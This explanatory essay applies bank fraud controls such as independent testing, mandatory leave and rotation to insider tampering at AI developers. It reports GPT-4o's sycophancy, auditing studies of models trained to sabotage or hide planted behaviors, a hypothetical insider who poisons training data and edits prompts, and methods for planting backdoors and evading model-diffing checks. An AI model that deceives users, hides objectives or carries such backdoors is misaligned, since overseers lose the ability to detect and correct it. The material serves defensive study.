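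A chatbot's answers are harder to compare because they are free text, and a fixed list of measurements covers only what somebody thought of measuring. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of finding differences without such a list. In one, a language model reads both versions' outputs and describes how they differ. This method performed about as well as one that examines the models' internal activity, and it usually described the differences in more general terms. An AI developer could use it to list the differences that the engineer then has to explain.

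#### Tests the author has not seen

An engineer who knows all 400 test questions can make sure the model behaves well on them. An honest engineer may do this without meaning to, by adjusting the prompt until the test passes. The evaluator can show her half the questions, so she can find her own mistakes, and keep the rest secret. He should also replace the secret questions from time to time, because she learns something about them from each result.

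The tester should also limit and record the developer's attempts to pass. Suppose a bad change has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck because the model's answers vary from run to run. If the developer can submit it 20 times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the software keeps only the successful attempt, the log will show a pass and none of the failures.

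#### Small differences

The test also has to be large enough to detect the effect the evaluator is looking for. Suppose an insider makes a shopping assistant recommend one supplier in 12 percent of relevant answers, up from 10 percent. With 1,000 answers from each version, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 15 percent of the time, so most evaluators would dismiss it. With 5,000 answers from each, chance would produce such a gap about once in 700 tests.

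Testing more subjects produces more false alarms. If an evaluator compares the versions on 200 subjects and flags any gap that chance would produce 1 percent of the time, a harmless change will produce two false alarms on average. The evaluator can repeat the flagged comparisons with new questions. A real difference should appear again, while one caused by chance usually won't.

### From a one-line edit to a new model

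A developer that edits prompts every week can't test each edit for a month, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. The Federal Reserve's guidance scales the work to a model's materiality, which depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the model's output and what the bank uses the model for. The equivalent for a chatbot would be how many people a change reaches and how much harm a bad answer could do.

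One possible scheme is the following:

| Change | What the author declares | What evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | The intended effect, and that nothing else should change | Run a few hundred fixed questions on both versions, and explain every clear difference |
| Further training of an existing model | Each intended effect, and each new dataset or grader | Run thousands of questions on both versions, spend several days using the model, and try it on a small share of users |
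| New model | The expected abilities and manner, and a list of behaviors that should not change | Compare the listed behaviors, search for hidden ones, and widen the release in stages |

The rule about unexplained differences is less useful further down the table. After a one-line edit, most answers should stay much the same, so a new behavior stands out. A new model answers almost every question differently, and nobody could explain every difference. The developer can only choose some behaviors that should stay constant, such as how the model treats rival companies or political parties, and examine those closely. An insider who understands this will wait for a major release and hide her change among thousands of legitimate ones.

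Testing small changes separately is not enough, because they can interact. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately, combines them into one updated model and then evaluates that model. In April 2025 the company had to withdraw a model produced this way.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

The update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. No insider was involved, but the case is a good test of independent evaluation because some of the evaluators noticed something.

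OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

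The new version generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

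OpenAI weighed good metrics against testers' doubts and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, the model was clearly misbehaving. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The A/B test had a further problem, because OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A good result would therefore partly show that the training had worked. A controller would have the same problem if he checked a trader's bond prices against quotes she had collected.

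Vague doubts can't be allowed to block releases, because somebody nearly always has one. But staff could have tested this one by showing both versions, say, 200 bad business plans and counting how often each praised them, which would probably have taken a day or two. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that an automatic comparison of the old and new models' internal features could have flagged the sycophancy before release, but that is a conjecture.

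OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process. These measures give evaluators more power to block a launch, but OpenAI's post does not specify who decides when testers' judgments conflict with the metrics. The company had expected the update that led to these changes to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, but it later concluded that no launch is small.

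### What a test of 5,000 prompts can miss

Sycophancy showed up in so many conversations that users noticed it within days, but an insider trying to hide a behavior would choose a rarer one. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts, and an evaluator tests it on 5,000 prompts chosen at random. The chance that none of them sets off the behavior is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, so she has only a 39 percent chance of seeing it even once. She would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance.

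The tester also has to recognize the behavior. If her grading software spots it only half the time, her chance of finding it with 5,000 prompts falls to about 22 percent. And if the software finds one strange answer among 5,000, she may take it for one of the odd mistakes every model makes.

Testing after release helps find rare behaviors, because users supply far more prompts than any evaluator can. If a model answers 100 million prompts a day, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 prompts will occur about 10,000 times. Evaluators can search a sample of those conversations, subject to privacy rules.

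Running more test prompts doesn't help if none of them contains the condition that triggers the behavior. Suppose a coding model inserts security flaws only when it works for one bank, and none of the test prompts mentions that bank. The chance of seeing a flaw is zero whether the evaluator runs 5,000 prompts or 5 million. She would do better to vary the conditions, for example with 20 prompts for each of the company's 500 largest customers. Those 10,000 prompts would have a reasonable chance of exposing a backdoor triggered by a customer's name.

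Attackers can respond by combining conditions. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of American code and a company name that the developer's own tests don't contain. A random password of ten lowercase letters is even harder to find, because there are about 141 trillion possibilities and an evaluator doesn't know which one to try, or even that there is a password.

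### Searching for behaviors that somebody planted

An auditor can look for clues and follow them, as a human investigator would. Nobody knows which released models contain hidden behaviors, so researchers measure auditors' success by planting a behavior in a model and asking other people to find it.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to establish a detection rate, and the same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer.

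Software agents can repeat the challenge as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that chats with a model, searches its training data and examines its internal activity. The agent solved the challenge in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to stick with its first idea, but running many copies at once and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. The tools for searching training data and examining the model's internals were both essential to success, so a developer should probably give both to its evaluators. The researchers had also used this challenge while building the agent, so its results may be better here than they would be on other challenges.

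Another of Anthropic's agents had an easier job. Researchers told it which behavior to look for and asked it to build a test. In 88 percent of attempts, its test could distinguish models with the behavior from models without it. Much of the difficulty of an audit is therefore in guessing what might be wrong. A declared purpose helps a little, because it gives the auditor a list of differences to set aside.

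#### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test by planting 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. The behaviors included inventing citations, flattering users and quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the models not to admit to it. This gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

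The auditor was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. With the best extra tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0 percent.

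The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. It was lowest, averaging 22.2 percent across the tools, for models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training to deny the behavior. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An insider can choose her training method, so 22 percent is probably a better estimate than 58 percent of how often testers would find a behavior she had planted.

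One planted behavior made the model give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations, because the model generated users who claimed to work at Anthropic and the agent followed up on that clue. With the tool, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, though both had received the weaker form of training to deny the behavior. Having a model write user messages can therefore reveal a condition that testers would not have thought of.

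These rates may overstate the auditor's success, because in a real audit nobody would reveal which of the ten guesses was right, and staff would have to investigate them all. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviors added by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop throughout a model's training. A stronger agent with more time might do better, though.

#### Three saboteurs among five models

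In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

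He got all five right. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one the researchers had trained to do as much damage as possible. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two correctly, but that evidence was lost when it averaged and summarized thousands of conversations.

In a hypothetical test where 2,090 conversations each score 2 out of 10 for suspicious behavior and ten score 10, the average is 2.04, which nobody would notice. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. Anyone who reviews a test report should do the same, because an insider's change may affect only a handful of answers out of thousands, and a report that contains only averages will hide them.

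The saboteurs were easy to detect in some ways. The researchers had not trained them to hide from an audit, and one saboteur stated in its written reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers have already built models with secret loyalties that testing from outside does not detect.

#### What a clean result is worth

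A developer can use detection rates like these to judge how much a clean audit should reassure it. Suppose it believes that 1 model in 100 contains a planted behavior, and that its auditors never accuse a clean model. If the auditors find 58 percent of planted behaviors, a clean result lowers the chance that a model contains one from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent (0.42 ÷ 99.42). If they find only 22 percent, the chance falls only to about 0.8 percent.

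Each developer would have to measure its own detection rate, because published figures come from other models and other auditors. As with code reviewers, it could plant a few altered models among the real release candidates and count how many its evaluators catch. The people who alter the models must not test them, and the release software must prevent the altered models from reaching customers.

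## Mandatory leave and staff rotation

An insider who knows how her colleagues test a model can prepare for their tests and, while she is at work, explain away anything odd they find. Mandatory leave removes her for a while and gives her job to somebody else. Bank supervisors have recommended mandatory leave for decades.

### Why banks send people away

In letter SR 96-37 (1996), the Federal Reserve told its supervisors that banks should keep employees in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because most frauds and embezzlements "require the continual presence of the wrongdoer". The letter cited recent trading losses without naming any bank, but the losses at Barings and Daiwa had come to light the year before.

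Suppose a trader has lost 3 million dollars and hides the loss by booking an invented trade that appears to have gained the same amount. The back office will ask the other bank to confirm the trade in a few days, so she cancels it just before then and books another. She can keep this up for months, but only if she is at her desk on the right day each time. If she is away for two weeks, the back office asks the other bank about the invented trade, and the other bank has no record of it.

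The conditions are in an attachment, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025), which it revised in October 2025 only to remove references to reputational risk:

- The bank first works out which positions are sensitive. It looks mainly at people who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or get at its books, and at those who can influence them. Trading and wire transfer deserve particular attention, especially where the same people also reconcile records.
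- The absence lasts at least two consecutive weeks, and always long enough for all pending transactions to clear.
- The bank cuts off the employee's remote access to its systems.
- Colleagues do not take instructions from her and carry them out.
- Another employee processes her daily work. The Federal Reserve considers this the most important condition, because it brings unusual activity to the surface.
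- Managers document every exception and tell the internal auditors who is exempt and why.

A bank can rotate staff between jobs instead of sending them on leave, or combine the two. The Federal Reserve suggests continuous rotation particularly for smaller banks, which may struggle to cover a long absence. It doesn't specify how often employees should take leave, whereas CEBS, the European supervisors' committee, suggested that traders take it every year.

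### What the fraud figures can and cannot show

The Federal Reserve gave no figures to support its claim about the wrongdoer's presence. The best-known figures on leave come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys its members every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. In 27 percent of them, the employer had job rotation or mandatory vacation.

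| | With rotation or mandatory vacation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Median time before detection | 8 months | 12 months |

These figures show a correlation and don't establish that mandatory leave halves the cost of fraud. Organizations that require leave probably take other precautions too. All 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower median losses, including employee support programs, where the median was $80,000 with a program and $125,000 without. Support may keep some people from stealing, but it is hard to believe that it cuts losses by a third. Much of that gap probably reflects other differences between organizations that offer such programs and those that don't, and the same could be true of leave.

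Among organizations with at least 100 employees, 32 percent had rotation or mandatory vacation, against 8 percent of smaller ones. Size can't explain much of the gap in losses, though, because the median loss was $126,000 at the smallest organizations and between $100,000 and $123,000 at the others. Industry may matter more for the time to detection. The 439 cases in banking and financial services lasted a median of 8 months, the same as cases with rotation or leave. If many of the organizations with mandatory leave are banks, because supervisors press banks to require it, some of the faster detection may be due to other things banks do.

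ACFE's method of collecting cases adds further doubt. It asked each examiner about the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, and it could use only 2,402 of 10,276 responses. The data leave out undetected frauds, including any that stayed hidden through a two-week absence. ACFE also counts rotation and vacation as one control, so readers can't tell from its figures which of them works. Its list of how frauds were detected has no entry for a stand-in who noticed something, though some of those discoveries may be among the 43 percent of frauds that surfaced through a tip.

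ACFE data also fit the Federal Reserve's reasoning. Frauds by people who had refused to take vacations caused a median loss of $250,000, against $104,000 for all cases, and lasted a median of at least 18 months. But the examiners described the fraudsters' habits after they knew who was guilty, and many honest people also skip vacations.

The case for mandatory leave therefore rests mostly on the mechanism, which is that an absence should expose a fraud that needs daily attention. Whether this holds at an AI company depends on what the insider has done.

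### The same conditions for an engineer

At an AI developer, people in sensitive positions would include anyone who can write to the store of released weights, edit a live system prompt, restart a training run, or choose its data and graders. They would also include the people who run the logs and checking programs, since they can hide what others do.

To cut off an engineer's access, the company has to disable her login, end any open sessions, and cancel any keys that let her programs connect to servers. It also has to cancel any access tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and change any shared team passwords she knows.

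Access keys are easy to overlook when engineers go on leave, and a forgotten key could let them keep access for weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They used the models for things outside their assigned work but took no weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks and the company learned of it from an outside tip.

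An engineer on leave may have dozens of scheduled jobs, programs that run at set times under her account, and some of them are necessary. Her stand-in should read each one and restart it under his own name if the company needs it. AI agents need the same treatment, because an agent with her permissions could edit files, close alerts and answer colleagues' messages while she is away. A leave policy that lists only people would leave out these agents, the same gap that Pistillo and colleagues found in American policies on insiders.

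Colleagues also need to know that they can't act on the absent employee's messages, including instructions such as "Just run the script in my folder", even if that is the quickest way to fix a fault.

Applied to model development, the Federal Reserve's condition about pending transactions means that every recurring task should run at least once while the developer is away. If the company releases a new prompt every week, two weeks of leave are enough. If it releases new weights every two months, she would have to time her leave to include a release.

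### Two weeks, day by day

Suppose an engineer maintains a shopping assistant's system prompt, which the company releases every Thursday, and runs a job every Monday night that fine-tunes the model on new examples. After each release, she logs in to the servers and secretly adds a line telling the model to favor one supplier. Every Wednesday, a program compares the running prompt with the approved one and sends her an alert, which she closes as a false alarm. Last winter she also slipped 250 poisoned examples into the approved training data, which gave the model a backdoor.

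- **The Friday before.** An evaluator saves 5,000 of the assistant's answers to a fixed set of questions. The stand-in takes a list of the engineer's scheduled jobs from the company's systems and compares it with her handover notes. The notes list 12 jobs and the systems show 14.
- **Day 1, Monday.** Security staff cancel her access. The stand-in reads the two unlisted jobs. One deletes old test files and the other draws a chart that nobody uses. That night he runs the training job from her written instructions and it fails.
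- **Day 2, Tuesday.** He doesn't phone her. He finds in the logs of earlier runs that she always set one option by hand, gets a colleague to approve the same setting, adds it to the instructions and runs the job again.
- **Day 3, Wednesday.** The checking program reports that the running prompt contains a line that the approved one lacks. The stand-in sees that the engineer has closed the same alert 26 times. He saves a copy of the line and tells the internal auditors.
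- **Day 4, Thursday.** The weekly release replaces the prompt on every server, and nobody puts the line back.
- **Day 5, Friday.** The evaluator asks the same questions again. The assistant now recommends the supplier in 10 percent of relevant answers, down from 14 percent, and nothing in Thursday's release explains the drop.
- **Day 6, Saturday.** An AI agent outside the company's systems tries to log in to a server with one of the engineer's keys. The key no longer works, and the server logs the attempt.
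- **Day 7, Sunday.** Nothing happens.
- **Day 8, Monday.** The training job runs from the corrected instructions without trouble.
- **Day 9, Tuesday.** The stand-in repeats last month's training job from the written record, using the same data, code and settings.
- **Day 10, Wednesday.** The repeated model scores about as well as the original, so he finds nothing wrong. The checking program reports no difference in the prompt for the first time in six months.
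- **Day 11, Thursday.** The second release goes out, and again nobody adds a line.
- **Day 12, Friday.** The stand-in, the evaluator and an auditor go through the list of breaks. They can explain the unlisted jobs and the missing option. They can't explain the closed alerts or the agent, so they decide that the engineer will not get her access back until she has answered for both.
- **Days 13 and 14.** Her access stays off over the weekend.

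The absence exposed the line in the prompt but not the backdoor. The poisoned examples were in the approved data, so when the stand-in repeated the training job, he trained the same backdoor into his copy and took its match with the original as a good sign.

The company was also lucky, because Wednesday's check would have found nothing if the engineer had removed her line before leaving. An insider usually knows her leave dates well in advance, so the evaluator should also save answers at random times during the year and compare them with answers from the weeks when she is away. A drop that began the day before her leave and ended the day after would be hard to explain. Managers could also occasionally send people on leave at short notice. ACFE found that surprise audits were associated with half the median loss and duration, though those figures have the same weaknesses as the figures on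 leave.

### Which tampering needs upkeep

Unlike the backdoor, the line in the prompt needed upkeep, meaning work the insider has to repeat to keep a change in place or hidden.

| Tampering | What the insider must repeat | What her absence would probably expose |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the live prompt by hand | The edit, after every release | The model's answers change when a release removes the edit |
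| Changing weights in a server's memory | The change, after every restart | The answers change after a restart |
| Falsifying a training run's log | False entries, for as long as the run departs from the plan | The log stops agreeing with the plan |
| Closing alerts by hand | Closing each new alert | The alerts reach the stand-in |
| Adding a rule that mutes alerts | Nothing | Nothing, unless the stand-in reviews the rules |
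| Putting poisoned data in the approved manifest | Nothing | Nothing |
| Planting a backdoor in released weights | Nothing | Nothing |

A stand-in can increase the upkeep an insider's scheme needs while she is away. If he restarts every server on the first day, any changes she made only in memory are lost, and she isn't there to restore them. He can also delete every rule that mutes alerts and see which alerts return.

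An insider can reduce the work she must do to keep a scheme going by automating it, as the engineer tried to do with her agent, or by sharing it with an accomplice. Employees should therefore not choose their own stand-ins, who might be accomplices, just as they should not choose their own reviewers.

ACFE's figures on concealment give limited support to the idea that fraud takes continuing work to hide. Some concealment was involved in 89 percent of the frauds. The most common method was creating false physical documents, in 39 percent of cases, and 7 percent involved forced or altered reconciliations. But somebody can conceal a fraud by forging a single invoice and never have to do anything more, so 89 percent is an upper limit on the share that needed constant attention.

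An insider who plants a backdoor by poisoning training data may have to maintain it over a longer period. When the developer replaces the model, she has to poison the new model's data too, unless the developer reuses the old data. Sending her on leave while colleagues prepare the data for a major run would therefore be more useful than doing so in a quiet month, but the company can also least spare her during that preparation.

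### What the rule costs

Few people can manage a large training run. If a run uses 10,000 chips that cost 2 dollars an hour each, every idle hour costs 20,000 dollars, and a stand-in who takes 12 hours to fix a fault that a colleague could fix in one costs the company an extra 220,000 dollars. A small training team is in much the same position as a small bank, so the Federal Reserve's alternative of continuous rotation may suit it better. Two engineers could take turns running the job from the start, switching every two weeks, each without access while the other is in charge, so that neither has to take over an unfamiliar run.

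Handovers also cause mistakes. In the example, the stand-in lost a night's training because of an option that nobody had written down. This partly supports the rule, since the company would have found the gap at a worse time if the engineer had resigned. But when a run costs millions, the developer should have the stand-in practice on a small run first.

If something goes badly wrong and managers call the absent engineer, they should record the call as an exception and tell the auditors, as a bank would. If she gets her access back even for an hour, the two weeks should start again, because an hour is enough to renew most kinds of tampering.

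A more serious drawback of rotation is that it gives more people access. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report how many employees and contractors have each level of access, and they count tightly limited access as evidence of safety. A company that rotated 12 people through a job that four used to do would rightly look worse on that measure. If each person has a 1 in 500 chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one of them is rises from about 0.8 percent to 2.4 percent.

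Rotation gives more people access, but each for less time. Shorter access helps against tampering that needs upkeep, but does little to stop someone planting a backdoor, who may need only an afternoon. Rotating many people through training data preparation could therefore increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Rotating the people who answer alerts is better, because it takes little effort and doesn't have to give anyone the power to change the model. In the example, it would have exposed the altered prompt within weeks.

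Mandatory leave doesn't have to give anyone new access if the stand-in already has the access the work requires. In a small team, however, the stand-in may be the person who normally approves the absent engineer's changes. Someone else then has to approve the stand-in's changes, or the company gives up dual authorization for two weeks to enforce leave.

### Whether any AI developer requires it

No AI developer appears to have announced a mandatory leave rule like the Federal Reserve's. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections highlighted two-party authorization, limits on outgoing data, change management procedures and control over the software on employees' computers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a typical frontier AI company using developers' published documents and other sources. It assumes the company's security includes multi-party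 access to the most sensitive assets, hardware security keys and central detection of unusual activity, but not mandatory leave.

Outsiders who write about insider threats at AI companies have not asked for mandatory leave either. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report on background checks, access, logging, multi-party authorization and tests that simulate an insider's attack, but they do not mention leave or rotation. They also quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3 because defending against them would take more investment in security than the company had yet made. A two-week absence would take less investment, though it would do little against a spy with a backdoor.

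OpenAI sent its staff home for a week in the summer of 2025. According to Futurism, it wanted to keep them from leaving for Meta, which had just hired at least eight of its researchers, and to give people who worked up to 80 hours a week a rest. Executives kept working, Firstpost reported. As a control, the shutdown would have failed the Federal Reserve's most important condition for mandatory leave, that someone else does the absent employee's work, because everybody was away at once.

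A developer may have a leave rule that it hasn't published. Delaney and colleagues suggest giving regulators most details of insider defenses in confidence, because a malicious employee could exploit them. That is sensible for the design of a monitoring system, but employees already know the leave rules they have to follow, so publishing one would reveal little.

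## Why hidden trades come to light and hidden model changes may not

A rogue trader has to keep working to hide her fraud because other people hold evidence of it. An engineer who plants a backdoor may leave no evidence with anyone else, so she can take leave without worrying about being caught. Understanding what makes a trade hard to hide helps show how much of a bank's protection carries over to an AI developer.

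### Four properties of a trade

**Anyone with the training can read a trade ticket.** A purchase of 10 million euros at 1.10 dollars per euro means the same thing to a trader, a clerk and an auditor.

A counterparty bank keeps its own record of each trade and has reason to keep it accurate because it wants to be paid correctly.

**The trade settles in cash on a known date.** Either 10 million euros arrive or they don't.

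Hidden trading losses tend to grow until the bank notices them. Suppose a trader secretly buys stock-index futures worth 200 million dollars. Futures exchanges collect losses in cash every day, so if the index falls 2 percent, the bank must pay 4 million dollars by the next morning. If she tries to win the money back by betting 1 million dollars and doubling the bet after each loss, seven losses in a row cost 127 million dollars.

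These properties help only if somebody checks. At Daiwa, nobody independent of the trader checked the custodian's record, but they could have. The table shows whether each property holds for the three things an insider can alter in an AI system.

| Property | Prompt edit | Weights change | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record that trained people can read | Yes | No | Partly |
| A counterparty with its own record | No, unless users extract the prompt | Only if the company publishes the weights | For some inputs |
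| Settlement on a known date | No | No | Partly |
| A loss that grows until it shows | If the edit affects many answers | Not if the change stays dormant | If the aim is sabotage |

A colleague can read every word of a prompt edit, but nobody can tell the purpose of a model's weights by reading them. A training run falls between the two. A reviewer can read the code, the settings and any single document, but she can't read all of the billion documents that the run turns into weights.

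**Counterparty.** A chatbot's users see its replies, but its prompt stays on the developer's servers. Users sometimes coax a model into repeating its prompt, but can't be sure the copy is accurate. Anyone who downloads a company's published weights can compare them with later copies, but outsiders have no such record of private weights. In a training run, a data supplier knows which files it delivered and a cloud company knows how many hours of computing it sold. Neither would notice if an insider added 250 documents to the training data.

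An invented trade can't deliver real euros at settlement, but no payment depends on whether a prompt or a weights file contains a hidden change. A company may retire a model after a few months without learning what was in it. Staff do test the finished model when a training run ends, which resembles settlement, but a model with a backdoor can pass those tests.

Growing losses can expose a hidden trade, but a hidden model change may not cause losses that grow. When a prompt edit affects many answers, complaints pile up, as they did within hours at xAI. An edit that slightly favors one supplier may never produce a complaint. A backdoor in the weights does no harm until someone uses the trigger, and may then do all its harm in one day. Sabotage of a training run wastes computing time and tends to raise the model's prediction errors, which engineers watch. Subversion can leave both computing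 time and prediction errors normal.

### Reading a change

Even a readable change may have unexpected effects. xAI later blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in part on an instruction to keep replies engaging, which a reviewer could have read and approved in seconds.

Staff can't even tell a large change to a model's weights from a small one by counting the numbers that differ. Suppose a company trains a model for one more day on harmless customer-service examples. Ordinary training adjusts nearly every weight a little. If an insider had added 250 poisoned examples that day, nearly every weight would still differ from the old version. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with ordinary software, where security tools can flag a modified line of code.

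Two models' files can also differ when the models behave identically. A tiny network might have two internal units, one that multiplies the input by 2 and another that multiplies it by 3, and then add 5 times the first result to 7 times the second. Its weights are 2, 3, 5 and 7. If somebody swaps the two units, the file reads 3, 2, 7 and 5. Every position in the file now holds a different number, but the network gives the same output as before for every input, such as 31 for an input of 1.

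### Comparing models before and after

Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to compare two versions of a model, which they call model diffing. They can compare the two versions' weights, their activations (the numbers a model computes internally while processing text) or their scores for possible next words.

Comparing activations works surprisingly well on models with narrow extra training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and altered models on the first few words of 10,000 unrelated web texts, averaged the difference between the two models' activations, and translated that average into words. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through training only on sequences of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

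An AI agent used these results to try to work out what each of 33 altered models had learned, and it identified the broad subject for 91 percent of them. The best agent that could only chat with the models identified the subject for 39 percent, although it could send ten times as many messages.

The traces were strong partly because the extra training was uniform. Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the training examples weakened them considerably, and the broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few traces or none. An insider could therefore make her changes harder to detect by mixing her examples into a large, varied dataset. She may be easier to catch if she adds a separate burst of training at the end. Minder and colleagues could still identify narrow training when they compared the altered chatbot with the raw model from before its chat training.

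Comparing output scores needs no access to a model's internals. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran the original and changed models on 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions, they noted the 100 words or parts of words whose scores had risen most, then counted which came up most often. They tried this on a model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, and then to hide them. One was that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. "Chocolate" came eighth on the list, and the list as a whole pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. A belief about Spanish answers surfaced only with Spanish or multilingual text.

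In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted the old weights from the new ones and used a standard mathematical method to find the main directions of the change. They then watched for activations that lined up unusually well with those directions. Across nine sets of backdoored models, the method flagged 93 to 100 percent of the answers that followed a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of harmless requests. It monitors a model in service, so it may not reveal a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger.

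#### How an insider could hide from the comparison

Because each group had tested its method on different models, nobody could tell which worked best. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights and tested all three kinds of comparison on them. One backdoor made the model bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a secret code. They also trained a stealthier version of each backdoor by penalizing the model whenever it made the telltale words more likely in answers to ordinary prompts.

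Each method ranked about 72,600 words. The table shows the rank of the first whale-related word for the best version of each method.

| What the method compares | Ordinary whale backdoor | Stealthier version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1st | 1st |
| Activations | 2nd | 368th |
| Output scores | 1st | 8,582nd |

The best weight comparison put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. But an insider could defeat it by reordering the model's internal units, as in the example with 2, 3, 5 and 7, or by training only the parts of the network that read information, not the parts that write it. Those tricks didn't fool the other two methods. No single method resisted every trick, so a developer should run at least two. An insider who knows the developer is doing this will try to combine the tricks.

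An evaluator would have a harder time than these rankings suggest, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew they were looking for whales, and she would have to notice that "whale" was odd in a list of mostly meaningless words. The researchers also trained clean models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For a backdoor that switched off the model's refusals, the comparisons flagged refusal words in the clean model too. Those words showed that the training had affected refusals, which honest safety training also does.

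Attributing a difference to the right cause is a general problem in model diffing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, some researchers have tried to solve it by changing the model and the data in separate steps, and others by improving the tools for finding the relevant internal directions. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues reliably isolated the directions responsible for new behaviors in ten test models, the largest with 9 billion weights.

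All these methods need a trustworthy earlier version to compare with. A developer that keeps its checkpoints has one for every stage of training and should compare them stage by stage. Comparing only the raw model with the finished product would mix an insider's changes with months of legitimate ones, much as a yearly profit figure would hide one bad trade. A model trained from scratch on poisoned data has no clean earlier version.

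### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable, under assumptions like those that protect encrypted messages. This means that no test that runs in a reasonable time (formally, a time bounded by a fixed power of the model's size) can tell a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing.

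"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results about classifiers. It gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their forms, such as a few cents on the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

#### When the tester can only ask questions

The result for testers who can only send inputs and read answers applies to any classifier. It relies on digital signatures like the one on a manifest. The dishonest trainer adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier with whatever answer the trainer wants. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one.

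Someone who opens the file might see the added component, because this construction is not designed to hide it. A lab that compares the network's design with the approved one would have a good chance of finding it.

#### When the tester can see everything

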